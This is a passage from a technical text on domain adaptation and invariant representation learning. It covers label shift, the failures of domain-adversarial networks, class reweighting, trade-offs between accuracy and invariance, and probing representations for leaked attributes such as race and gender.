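If every kind of target input also occurs in the source, a model can learn the labels without alignment. Statisticians weight each source example by p_T(x)/p_S(x), its probability in the target divided by its probability in the source, and train on the weighted examples. The weights become very uneven if some target inputs are rare in the source, and the method fails if some never occur there.

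Alignment is attractive because it does not require the domains' inputs to overlap. Adversarial training considerably raised accuracy on the coloured digits of MNIST-M, even though MNIST contains only black-and-white digits. But without overlap, success depends on an assumption about how labels carry over from one domain to the other, and the data cannot confirm that assumption.

Matching densities can also be the wrong goal when the domains do overlap. Johansson and colleagues compared two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the source covered the whole target but with different densities, and in the second, part of the target lay outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) was larger for the first pair, although only full coverage guarantees that the target labels can be learned. They instead proposed a measure of missing coverage, which was 0 for the first pair and 0.33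 for the second.

### Classes in different proportions

Label shift is a difference between domains in how common each class is. In its strict form, examples of any one class also look the same in both domains. Suppose that 50% of the scans from hospital A show the disease, compared with 90% of those from hospital B. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the errors for fairness between groups of people, and the same proof works for hospitals:

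1. If z has the same distribution in both hospitals, any classifier that uses only z predicts the disease at the same rate r in both.
2. A classifier's prediction rate can differ from the true rate only through errors, so ε_A ≥ |0.5 − r| and ε_B ≥ |0.9 − r|.
3. Adding these gives ε_A + ε_B ≥ |0.5 − r| + |0.9 − r| ≥ 0.4.

At least one hospital therefore has an error rate of 20% or more, however good the encoder is. If the classifier makes no errors in hospital A, then r = 0.5 and at least 40% of the predictions in hospital B are wrong. Since the limit holds for every classifier on z, the best joint error λ is also at least 0.4, even if it was zero on the original scans. Funke and colleagues' proposition about correlated factors describes the same conflict, with the hospital and the disease as the two factors.

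Zhao and colleagues had derived a more general bound, which uses the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. This is the average KL divergence of two distributions from their even mixture, and it lies between 0 and 1 bit. They showed that:

√JS(labels) ≤ √JS(representations) + √ε_S + √ε_T

The first divergence compares the class proportions in the two domains, and the second compares the distributions of z. Whenever the label divergence is at least as large as the representation divergence, it follows that:

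ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½ ( √JS(labels) − √JS(representations) )²

For class proportions of 50% and 90%, the JS divergence is h(0.7) − ½[h(0.5) + h(0.9)] ≈ 0.147 bits. With perfect alignment, the bound is about 0.07, compared with 0.4 from the direct argument. It is weaker because the proof uses the JS divergence in place of the difference in class proportions, which replaces 0.4 with 0.147, and then halves the result when converting the sum of square roots into a sum of errors. The halving is needed to cover the case in which both errors are equal.

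The general bound is still useful because an ideal adversary measures the JS divergence between the two hospitals' representations. If both hospitals contribute equally many scans, this divergence equals the mutual information (MI) between z and the hospital. A classifier that makes no errors in either hospital therefore needs a representation that carries at least 0.147 bits (0.10 nats) about the hospital, so the best adversary's loss can be at most 0.59 nats. If training pushes that loss up to 0.69 nats, a perfect classifier is impossible.

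### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Wu, Winston and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, tested these proportions on artificial data, with 50% positives in the source and 90% in the target. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) of Ganin and colleagues reached 59.1% target accuracy, close to the 60% maximum that follows from the direct argument for a classifier with no source errors. The same network without an adversary reached 89.4%. When the target was also balanced, DANN exceeded 99%, so the label shift caused the failure.

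Zhao and colleagues tracked DANN's accuracy during training on MNIST, SVHN and USPS, a set of handwritten digits whose classes are less evenly balanced than those of MNIST. In all four pairs of datasets they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, even though accuracy on the source training data kept improving. An engineer who watches only the source accuracy and the adversary would not notice this decline. It was steeper when they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and used the full USPS dataset as the target.

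The digit experiments in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* used MNIST as the source and removed more and more digit classes from the target. When the target was also MNIST, the source covered it completely and adaptation was unnecessary, but DANN's error rose steadily with each removal. When the target was MNIST-M, DANN helped if only a few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than a network trained on the source alone.

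Johansson and colleagues then froze DANN's encoders and trained new classifiers on their outputs, using the target labels. These classifiers were almost as accurate as networks trained entirely on the target. The representation still contained information about the digits, but alignment had moved some target digits into regions that the source classifier assigned to other digits. Training a new classifier with target labels can therefore recover much of the lost accuracy without retraining the encoder.

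### Reweighting the classes

If engineers know the class proportions in both domains, they can correct for the difference by giving each source example of class y the weight w(y) = P_T(y)/P_S(y). The adversary then compares the target with the weighted source. In the hospital example, diseased scans from hospital A get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and healthy ones get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so diseased scans make up 90% of the weighted source, as they do in the target.

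The target proportions are usually unknown. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, estimate the weights from the classifier's predictions:

1. Measure on the source how often each combination of predicted and true class occurs. This gives the confusion matrix C.
2. Measure how often the classifier predicts each class in the target. This gives the vector μ.
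3. Find the weights w for which Cw is as close as possible to μ. No weight may be negative, and the implied target proportions must add up to 1.

Suppose the classifier is right about 90% of diseased scans and 90% of healthy ones. In hospital B, it predicts the disease for 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of scans. Taking this figure at face value would underestimate the true rate of 90%. The equations correct for the classifier's errors:

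0.45 w₁ + 0.05 w₀ = 0.82

0.05 w₁ + 0.45 w₀ = 0.18

The solution is w₁ = 1.8 and w₀ = 0.2, the correct weights. After every pass through the data, the method computes a new estimate and averages it with the previous one, which adds almost no computation.

The table compares target accuracy with and without the weights. In the subsampled versions, Tachet des Combes and colleagues kept only 30% of the examples from half of the source classes. VisDA has synthetic source images and real target images, and Office-Home contains everyday objects in several visual styles.

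| Task | No adaptation | DANN | Estimated weights | True weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and USPS | 77.2% | 93.2% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
| MNIST and USPS, subsampled | 75.7% | 83.2% | 92.5% | 94.5% |
| VisDA | 48.4% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 64.2% |
| VisDA, subsampled | 49.0% | 52.9% | 60.2% | 62.1% |
| Office-Home, subsampled | 51.3% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |

The estimated weights helped most where the class proportions differed most, and they gave most of the improvement that the true weights would have given. On the subsampled digits, DANN's accuracy fell after a few passes through the data, whereas accuracy with the weights kept rising. This supports Zhao and colleagues' explanation of the decline. The table overstates the accuracy DANN would reach in practice, because each figure is the best test accuracy at any point in training, and a user without target labels would not know when to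 stop.

Nearly all of the gain came from weighting the adversary's loss. Weighting only that loss raised DANN's accuracy on the subsampled digits to 94.4%, while weighting only the classifier's loss raised it to 84.5%. Weighting also raised the accuracy of CDAN, which gives the adversary the predicted class, from 88.2% to 93.2%. Conditioning on the predicted class therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it, and Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that the JS bound applies to CDAN too.

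Reweighting assumes that every target class occurs in the source, that the classifier distinguishes the classes well enough for the equations to have a unique solution, and that each class has the same distribution of z in both domains. Tachet des Combes and colleagues call the last assumption generalised label shift. It is weaker than ordinary label shift because a 7 may look different in MNIST and USPS as long as the encoder represents it the same way.

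The weights depend on this condition, however, and the encoder has to satisfy it during training. Suppose the encoder has swapped the two classes in hospital B, so that diseased scans look like healthy ones from hospital A. A classifier that is perfect on the source then predicts the disease for 10% of hospital B's scans, and the estimated weights are 0.2 and 1.8. The weighted source matches the target perfectly, so nothing reveals the mistake. The paper's theory guarantees that the estimate is stable once training has converged, but not that it is correct.

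*Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture* (2024) notes that most methods for label shift use the unlabelled target examples only to estimate the class proportions, and proposes using them to train the classifier as well.

### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues avoid estimating the proportions. Instead of requiring the two distributions of z to be equal, they require only that no value of z is much more common in the target than in the source:

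p_T(z) / p_S(z) ≤ 1 + β

The source may cover regions where the target has little probability mass, but not the reverse. The ratio of target to source density can be at most 1 + β. If 50% of source examples and 90% of target examples are positive, a perfect classifier needs a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 among the positives, so β must be at least 0.8.

One version of the method needs only a small change to the adversary's training. In each batch, it sorts the source examples by how much they resemble the target according to the adversary, and compares only the top fraction 1/(1 + β) with the target. With β = 0.8, it keeps 56% of the source examples. These can include all the positives, which make up 50% of the source, with negatives making up the other 6%. Positives would then account for 90% of the kept examples, as they do in the target.

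On the artificial data, this version reached 99.9% accuracy. The next table shows its results on digits with β = 4. The source always contained all ten digits in equal proportions.

| Source, target and target digits | Source only | DANN | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS, 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 81.0% |
| MNIST to USPS, 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 60.8% |
| MNIST to USPS, all | 66.7% | 78.5% | 82.0% |
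| USPS to MNIST, 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 83.5% |
| USPS to MNIST, 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| USPS to MNIST, all | 49.4% | 81.9% | 75.6% |

Relaxed alignment beat DANN in all four tests with missing digits, but scored 6 points lower than DANN in one of the two tests without label shift. The choice of β matters. For the digits 5 to 9 in USPS, β = 1 should have been just enough, since each remaining digit is twice as common in the target as in the source, yet accuracy was only 49.1%. A larger β weakens the guarantee, because the bound on the target error multiplies the source error by 1 + β.

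Relaxed alignment also permits swapped classes, so Wu and colleagues need a further assumption to rule them out. The target must consist of connected clusters, each with a single label and each overlapping the source. For example, if the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs and the target contains medium-sized and large ones, the domains overlap in the medium-sized animals. A continuous encoder cannot split a connected cluster into separate regions, so large cats have to stay with the medium-sized ones. This guarantee does not cover domains without any overlap, such as MNIST and MNIST-M.

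### Matching each class separately

With some target labels, engineers can match the domains class by class and prevent swaps directly. Tanwani (2020), in *DIRL*, trained a robot's object recogniser on simulated images and a small number of labelled photographs. The method uses one adversary for all examples and another for each class, and draws class-balanced batches. After an initial phase, it adds the unlabelled photographs that the classifier labels most confidently. A further loss pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. Recognition accuracy on real objects rose from 26.8% to 91.0%, and the robot grasped 86.5% of objects successfully. Some of the gain in accuracy probably comes from the real labels rather than the alignment.

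Class-wise matching should replace the comparison of whole domains, unless the classes have been balanced first. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) shows that requiring both kinds of invariance removes all predictive information when the class proportions differ. For two classes, the proof is short. Let p₁(z) and p₀(z) be the distributions of z for diseased and healthy scans, the same in both hospitals. If the overall distributions are also equal, then:

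0.5 p₁(z) + 0.5 p₀(z) = 0.9 p₁(z) + 0.1 p₀(z)

This simplifies to p₁(z) = p₀(z), so z contains no information about the disease. Tanwani's balanced batches reduce this conflict by training the adversary on similar class proportions from both domains.

Guessed labels are less reliable than real ones. If the classifier has swapped two classes, even its confident guesses for them are wrong, and using those guesses to match the domains reinforces the swap.

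### Combining batches of single cells

Biologists face label shift when they combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different batches. The batch is the domain and the cell type is the class, and batches rarely contain the same mixture of cell types. The measurements also vary with the laboratory, the instrument and the day, so cells of the same type look different in different batches. Batch correction tries to remove this technical variation and keep the differences between cell types.

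Suppose 20% of the cells in a tumour sample are cancer cells and a healthy sample contains none. If a method mixes the two samples perfectly, then by the same direct argument as for the hospitals, a classifier's error rates in the two samples add up to at least 20%. The classifier can miss every cancer cell, or it can find them all and also label at least 20% of the healthy sample as cancerous. Reweighting would not help if the tumour sample is the target, because the healthy source sample has no cancer cells to weight.

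In single-cell studies, the adversary in *LeCellModel* improved the combined data, but the one that Slavutsky and colleagues tested in CSVAE also erased much of the information about cell type. The CSVAE adversary was meant to hide a treatment rather than a batch, so the result shows only that such damage is possible.

Benchmarks therefore score the mixing of batches and the conservation of biology separately. A widely used benchmark, from *Benchmarking atlas-level data integration in single-cell genomics* (Luecken, Büttner and colleagues, 2021), has five measures of mixing and nine of biology. *Coralysis enables sensitive identification of imbalanced cell types and states*, which presents a method for batches with unequal mixtures of cells, reused all 14 measures.

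A combined score can hide the damage. *A harmonized single-cell RNA-seq atlas of human localized and metastatic prostate cancers* gives mixing a weight of 0.4 and biology a weight of 0.6, so a method that scores 1.0 for mixing and 0.5 for biology gets the same total (0.70) as one that scores 0.4 and 0.9. The atlas also rescales every measure to give the best of the compared methods 1 and the worst 0, so a high score for biology means only that the other methods did worse.

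Even the separate score for biology can miss the loss of a cell state that nobody has labelled. *Leveraging Multi-Tissue, Single-Cell Atlases as Tools to Elucidate Shared Mechanisms* explains that nobody knows the true structure of the corrected data, so benchmarks check whether cells with the same user-defined label stay together. The review also reports that no method is best on all data, and advises users to compare methods on their own data.

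*Sketching T cell atlases in the single‐cell era* recommends clustering each batch separately and checking whether the same clusters survive correction, so that the evaluation doesn't depend only on existing labels. Rare populations that occur in only a few batches need the most attention, because a method that rewards mixing improves its score by merging them with a common population.

### Comparisons with plain training

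In domain generalisation, the model trains on several labelled domains and must work in a new domain from which it has seen no data. Adversaries are easy to apply here, since they can compare the training domains. But the argument about prediction rates also applies to every pair of training domains, and invariance across those domains does not guarantee invariance in a new one.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, the best-known comparison. It tuned each method to the same extent and tested it on seven image datasets. Average accuracy was 66.6% for plain training on the pooled data, 66.1% for DANN and 65.6% for a version of DANN whose adversary takes the class into account. No method beat plain training by more than about one percentage point. Many earlier gains had therefore come from comparing a carefully tuned new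 method with a poorly tuned baseline.

Later work has looked for the conditions under which invariance helps. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) separates whether a method finds the part of the data that is the same in every domain from whether using only that part improves predictions in other domains. An average over a benchmark can hide these conditions. In Kaur and colleagues' digit experiments, for example, the benefit depended on whether the form of invariance suited the cause of each shift.

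Results from 2026 are still mixed, though they come from speech tests rather than a successor to DomainBed. Hiding which dataset a recording came from barely changed the average error of Liang and colleagues' fake-speech detector. In Kaloga and Kodrasi's tests, DANN made it easier to recognize Parkinson's disease in noisy recordings but usually worsened emotion recognition in a new language.

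## Choosing the strength of the penalty

If the objective is the task's cross-entropy plus λ I(z;d), with both terms in bits, the encoder discards a small amount of information about the unwanted factor d whenever doing so loses less than λ times that amount of information about the task. As λ rises from zero, the encoder first discards information about d that the task doesn't need, then starts to discard information that the task uses.

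Even at a very high weight, a penalty on I(z;d) lets the encoder keep information that is independent of d. The KL term of a variational autoencoder (VAE) penalises all information about the input, so a high weight β on that term can leave a representation with no information at all.

### Information collapse at high β

*Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs* (Vu, Wan and Wei, 2026) proves that, in one kind of model, the mutual information (MI) between the latent code z and the factors goes to zero whenever β exceeds 1. In this model, the factors are independent Gaussians, the input x is a linear mixture of them plus noise, and the encoder and decoder are linear. The encoder computes z = Bx + noise, where the matrix B is the gain. The optimality conditions give update rules for all the parameters, and after n rounds of updates the gain is at most a constant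 times 1/βⁿ. Even with β = 1.1, 50 rounds reduce this bound by a factor of 117. As the gain goes to zero, so does the MI. The mutual information gap (MIG) also falls, because it is a difference between MI values.

A short argument shows why the threshold is 1:

1. No decoder can predict x from z better than the true p(x|z), so the reconstruction term is at least H(x|z) = H(x) − I(z;x).
2. The average KL term is at least I(z;x), because the other two parts of Chen and colleagues' decomposition are never negative.
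3. The loss is therefore at least H(x) + (β − 1) I(z;x).

For β above 1, this limit is lowest when z contains no information about x. The model can reach this minimum if the decoder reproduces the data distribution without using z.

Most practical models do not meet this last condition. In the linear model, the decoder learns a full covariance matrix for its noise, so it can generate correlated Gaussian data from noise alone. An image decoder usually treats the pixels as independent once z is known, so it needs z to make neighbouring pixels match and would produce static without it.

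Wang and Ziyin (2022) showed in *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* that, when the decoder's noise variance is fixed, a direction of variation in the data disappears from z only when β times the noise variance reaches the variance in that direction. With a noise variance of 0.01, directions with variances of 0.05, 0.3 and 1 disappear at β = 5, 30 and 100. Raising β therefore removes factors in order of how strongly they change the data, weakest first, which may not be the order of their importance. This also explains how Higgins (2017) could get better results on images of faces and chairs with a tuned β above 1 than with β = 1. Learning the noise variance doesn't by itself determine whether collapse occurs, since Wang and Ziyin found cases with and without collapse for both learned and fixed variances.

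As a remedy, Vu and colleagues add the squared reconstruction error to the objective with its own weight, here written κ. Their equations imply that, near the collapsed solution, a direction with variance s survives if β is below 1 + 2κs, instead of below 1. In simulations with 100-dimensional data and five factors, positive values of κ preserved information about the factors even at β = 32.

They then trained convolutional VAEs on dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D-real, which contains photographs of a robot arm. They used β from 1 to 256 and ten random seeds. Training ran for 150,000 steps without the extra term, then for another 50,000 steps with κ between 0 and 32. Without the extra term, the separation scores on all three datasets peaked at an intermediate β and then fell. The fall was more gradual than in the linear model and largest on MPI3D-real. A positive κ improved reconstruction and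 kept the scores higher at large β.

If the decoder has fixed Gaussian noise with variance v, adding the extra term is exactly equivalent to dividing β by 1 + 2κv. The image decoders had no learned noise either, so a lower β might have achieved much of the same benefit. Vu and colleagues also acknowledge that preserving information does not make the factors identifiable.

### The price of removing a labelled factor

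Suppose that a task label y and an unwanted factor d are both evenly split yes-or-no variables and agree in 80% of examples. The true rate of "yes" labels is then 80% in the group where d is "yes" and 20% in the other group. If z is independent of d, the inequality on prediction rates implies that a classifier's error rates in the two groups add up to at least 0.6. The groups are equally large, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

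A simple code reaches this ceiling. Suppose the input determines both y and d, and the encoder outputs "yes", "no" or "unknown". It outputs the label for every example in which y and d disagree (20% of the data) and for a quarter of those in which they agree (another 20%), and "unknown" for the remaining 60%. Both values of d are then equally common within each output, so z is independent of d. A classifier that uses z is right on the 40% with known labels and on about half of the rest, so its accuracy is about 70%.

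The same kind of code, with more labels revealed, minimises the objective at lower weights. Up to λ ≈ 1.47, the encoder does best to reveal every label. Above that, the best share to reveal is 0.2 / (1 − 2^(1/λ − 1)):

| Weight λ | Labels revealed | Information about y | Information about d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.47 | 100% | 1.00 bits | 0.278 bits | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 0.68 bits | 0.087 bits | 84% |
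| 3 | 54% | 0.54 bits | 0.027 bits | 77% |
| 5 | 47% | 0.47 bits | 0.008 bits | 73% |
| Unlimited | 40% | 0.40 bits | 0 | 70% |

Most of the change happens at penalty weights between 1.5 and 5. An engineer who tried only 0.1, 1 and 10 would see no removal at the first two weights and almost complete removal at the third. The usable range also depends on the units and size of the losses, so a weight from one paper may be useless on another dataset.

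### The frontier between accuracy and invariance

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, plot every representation as a point, with I(y;z) on one axis and I(d;z) on the other. For yes-or-no variables that the input determines, they locate two corners of the possible region. Let Δ be the difference in the rate of y between the two groups:

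- A representation that is independent of d keeps at most H(y) − Δ H(d) bits about y. In the example, this is 1 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.4 bits.
- A representation that keeps everything about y has at least I(y;d) bits about d, or 0.278 in the example.

These are the last and first rows of the table. Choosing at random between the two encoders for each input, and recording the choice in z, reaches any point on the straight line between the corners. A trained model on the wrong side of this line therefore leaves room for improvement. The test is:

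I(d;z) / I(d;y) + H(y|z) / (Δ H(d)) > 1

A model that passes below 1 isn't necessarily optimal, because the true frontier can be better than the line. At 0.68 bits about y, the line is at 0.131 bits about d, but the code in the table carries only 0.087.

Zhao and colleagues applied the test to the Adult census records, with income as the task and sex as the unwanted factor. An ordinary network kept 0.216 bits about income and 0.092 about sex. Adversarial training lowered these to 0.202 and 0.068, removing 26% of the information about sex and 6% of the information about income. The left-hand side of the test is still about 5 for the adversarial model. However, the simple form of the test assumes that the input determines the label, and census records don't determine income. Even the ordinary network kept only about a quarter of the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about income, so noise in the data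 may account for much of the distance.

For continuous variables, they derived a curve instead of a line. If y and d have a positive correlation ρ and z may explain a fraction α of the variance of d, then z can explain at most this fraction of the variance of y:

( √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α )²

The formula holds for α up to ρ², and some representation reaches the limit if the features are Gaussian. With ρ = 0.6, a representation z from which d has been completely removed can explain at most 64% of the variance of y. Allowing z to explain 1% of the variance of d raises this limit to 73%, 5% raises it to 84%, and 10% to 90%. Removing the last traces of a factor therefore loses the most information about y per percentage point removed, so an engineer who can tolerate a small leak is better off allowing one.

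Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2022), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, compute a frontier from the training data. They replace MI with a kernel measure similar to the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) and restrict the encoder to functions built from a kernel. Maximising dependence on y minus weighted dependence on d then becomes an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution for each weight. The best number of coordinates equals the number of non-negative eigenvalues, which shrinks as the weight on d rises. With a fixed number of coordinates, the method could not reach full independence on their artificial data.

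To compare trained models with this curve, they tried 70 to 100 weights on each dataset, trained each neural method with five seeds, and plotted accuracy against dependence. The tasks included predicting employment from census data without using age. Neural networks trained with HSIC fell short of the curve even though HSIC detects every kind of dependence, which suggests that the problem was the optimisation. Adversarial training varied widely between seeds on the census data. On the artificial data it covered only a small part of the curve, because the adversary predicted only the average of d, and part of d depended on the input in ways that didn't change that average.

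The curve is close to optimal only for this measure and these inputs. The measure can miss some dependence unless z and functions of d are approximately jointly Gaussian. For photographs of faces, every method worked on features from a network already trained for the task, so a method that trains on the raw images might do better.

### Attributes that nobody chose to remove

A penalty on one labelled factor leaves all other attributes unprotected. Some researchers have hoped for least-privilege learning, in which a representation is useful for one task and reveals nothing else. A phone could then send an online service a representation of a face that reveals only the answer to the intended question.

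Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, made this goal precise. The label y already reveals any attribute that correlates with it, and the service has to learn the label. They therefore give the label to the attacker and measure what z adds about an attribute s:

gain = log₂ ( accuracy of guessing s from z and y / accuracy of guessing s from y alone )

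A representation satisfies the principle with limit γ if the gain is at most γ for every attribute. The paper measures usefulness in the same way, as the factor by which z improves on the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. It proves that if every label has a nonzero probability for every input, a representation that satisfies the principle with limit γ has a usefulness of at most γ. Suppose a task has two equally common labels and z predicts them with 90% accuracy, 1.8 times the accuracy of guessing. Then, whatever the training method, for any factor below 1.8 there is an attribute for which z improves the attacker's accuracy by more than that factor.

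The theorem covers every property that depends, possibly with some randomness, on the input and the label. It therefore doesn't prove that z reveals any particular attribute, such as race or sex, and the attribute that leaks may be one that nobody cares about. Stadler and colleagues accept that hiding one chosen attribute is sometimes possible. The theorem doesn't apply if the input determines the label, as when the task is to report whether a bank balance is negative. The representation can then be the label itself, which is perfectly accurate and reveals nothing beyond the label.

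They tested this in practice on 13,143 photographs of faces with 12 attributes, such as smiling and wearing heavy makeup. They trained a network to predict one attribute, then had an attacker try to infer the others from its representation. For every task, the attacker's gain for at least one other attribute exceeded the representation's usefulness. They then used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most. Its leakage fell, but in every case the leakage of another attribute still exceeded the representation's usefulness. A low leakage score for one factor is therefore not evidence that the representation keeps other factors private.

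### When removal can improve predictions

So far, removal has only cost accuracy. It can also help, but Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, show that this requires a difference between training and test data. They call removal effective if it takes out information about a person's group that ordinary training would have kept. They call it harmless if the representation still has all the information in the input that helps predict the test labels. If training and test data have the same distribution, removal cannot be both:

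1. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, keeps group information only if it helps predict the label.
2. If the test data have the same distribution, this information helps there too.
3. Removing it therefore loses useful information.

Removing group information could in principle still help a little, because real networks have limited data and may keep group information that is useless. Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and eye scans, covering 11 combinations of dataset and group attribute. When training and test data came from the same source, adding an adversary left accuracy about the same or lowered it for both groups in every combination.

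They also biased the training data against one group by corrupting its images, dropping some of its examples or changing some of its labels, then tested on unaltered data. The adversary helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the images were corrupted and a classifier could easily recognise the group from them. It helped little with the other two kinds of bias. When the group was hard to recognise, the adversary substantially lowered accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the features that reveal the group overlap with those that reveal the disease. These biases were artificial, and real ones may combine several causes.

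A penalty weight of zero will usually score best on a validation set drawn from the same source as the training data. A higher weight needs a separate justification, such as a limit on leakage or an expected change in the data.

### Running a sweep

The following procedure finds a usable weight for a labelled factor:

1. Set the goal before training. This can be a maximum leakage, or accuracy in a population where the correlation differs from that in the training data.
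2. Collect a validation set with labels for both the task and the unwanted factor. If the goal is accuracy under new conditions, the set must come from those conditions.
3. Train at weight zero and at weights that increase by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100. Then add weights where the results change quickly.
4. Train each setting with at least five seeds, and keep the failed runs.
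5. For every run, plot the task information or accuracy that remains against the information about the factor that an attacker can still recover.
6. Add the limits that follow from the joint table of labels, such as the 70% ceiling, and discard settings that another setting beats on both axes.
7. Choose the setting with the best validation accuracy among those whose seeds all meet the leakage limit, and measure the chosen model once on separate test data.

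In the example with 80% agreement, a limit of 0.03 bits would give a weight of 3 and an accuracy of 77%. If a trained model appears to exceed the 70% ceiling while its adversary detects no leakage, either some leakage went undetected or the validation data have a different joint table.

The results for each seed matter because an average can hide a failed run. If four runs leak almost nothing and one leaks everything, the average may look acceptable, but the next run with that weight could also leak everything. When training jumps between too little and too much removal, an engineer can also choose randomly between two encoders, as Zhao and colleagues describe. This gives an intermediate level of removal on average, but inputs that go through the leakier encoder get no extra protection.

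For unlabelled factors, the axes are the reconstruction error and a separation score such as the MIG. Vu and colleagues rescale the reconstruction error and 1 − MIG to run from 0 to 1 over all the settings they tried, and multiply each by a weight for its importance. They then choose the setting that minimises the larger of the two weighted values, with a small extra term to break ties. The MIG needs labels for the true factors, and the study of 12,000 models found no reliable substitute that works without labels. Labelling a few hundred examples for validation may therefore be a better use of effort than searching a finer grid of penalty weights.

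## Testing what information remains

At the end of domain-adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy is often no better than chance. This does not show that the encoder has removed the unwanted factor, because the adversary may be too weak or may lag behind the encoder. An attacker who trains a new classifier on the frozen encoder's output has an easier task, because the encoder no longer changes and training can continue until the classifier stops improving.

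### Race, gender and age in tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, measured the difference on two Twitter datasets, DIAL and PAN16. In DIAL, a model had inferred each author's race from location and wording, so the labels partly reflect dialect. In PAN16, annotators had recorded the gender and age group of 436 users. Elazar and Goldberg used about 160,000 tweets from each dataset for training and 10,000 for development.

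Elazar and Goldberg trained the encoder on one of two tasks, predicting whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis, or predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They deleted the emojis and mentions from the text beforehand. They also balanced the data so that the attribute was unrelated to the task label and a random guess was right half the time.

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word. The task classifier and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and gradient reversal trained the encoder against the adversary. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary for race on the emoji task had an accuracy of 49.0%. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The attacker's accuracy was higher, at 59.7%, on 166,000 tweets that the encoder had never processed.

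The other combinations of task and attribute showed the same pattern. The adversary's own accuracy was within four points of 50% in every row.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, encoder trained without adversary | Attacker, encoder trained with adversary | Task accuracy, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
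| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial training removed some information, but very little about gender. Attackers trained on 90% of the encoder's training tweets could still predict the attribute in the other 10% with 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the leakage was not just a failure to hide the attribute in new tweets.

Some of the leakage came through rare words. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and found that the tweets the attackers consistently classified correctly contained rarer words than the tweets that divided the attackers evenly. They suggest that rare words receive too few updates during training for the encoder to learn to hide them.

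Larger adversaries reduced leakage only sometimes. Increasing the adversary's hidden units from 300 to between 500 and 8,000 did not reduce the attacker's accuracy for race on the emoji task, which was 56.2% to 58.1%. For gender, 8,000 units lowered the attacker's accuracy from 58.5% to 55.4%. Using five adversaries with different starting points lowered it to 54.8% for race, 54.1% for gender and 55.7% for age. Using ten prevented the task classifier from learning, as did raising the penalty weight λ to 5 on the emoji task. When race and the emoji label were correlated in the training data, larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy from 60.6% to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

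### Converting accuracy to bits

An attacker's accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information (MI) between the representation z and the unwanted factor s. For a balanced yes-or-no factor and an attacker with accuracy a, the argument has three steps:

1. The attacker computes its guess g from z, so I(z;s) ≥ I(g;s) = H(s) − H(s|g).
2. For anyone who knows the guess, the only remaining uncertainty is whether it is right, so H(s|g) ≤ h(a).
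3. A balanced factor has H(s) = 1 bit, so I(z;s) ≥ 1 − h(a).

An accuracy of 56.0% implies at least 0.010 bits of information about race, and 63.1% implies at least 0.050 bits. Without the adversary, the corresponding bounds were 0.062 and 0.138 bits.

If an attacker predicts a factor with k equally common values at accuracy a, and so at error rate e = 1 − a, the block it reads contains at least log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1) bits about that factor, where h is the binary entropy function. In the voice experiment of Guta and colleagues, the attacker still identified the speaker, out of 251, in 6.2% of recordings. If the speakers were equally common, the linguistic block contained at least 0.16 bits about the speaker.

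The true value can be much higher than the bound. Suppose that 12% of tweets reveal the author's race with certainty and the rest reveal nothing. The best attacker is right about all of the 12% and half of the others, for an accuracy of 56%. But the representation contains 0.12 bits about race, about twelve times the bound. The attacker's cross-entropy on test data gives a better estimate because it also reflects how confident each prediction is. In this example, a well-trained attacker has a cross-entropy of 0.88 bits, and subtracting that from H(s) gives the full 0.12.

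If an attacker predicts the label no better than chance, the resulting lower bound on the remaining information is zero, which holds for every representation. A stronger attacker might still recover the label. In an extreme case, an encoder could store an encrypted copy of the label. No practical attacker could then do better than guessing, even though the representation would determine the label completely.

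### Stronger attackers on other data

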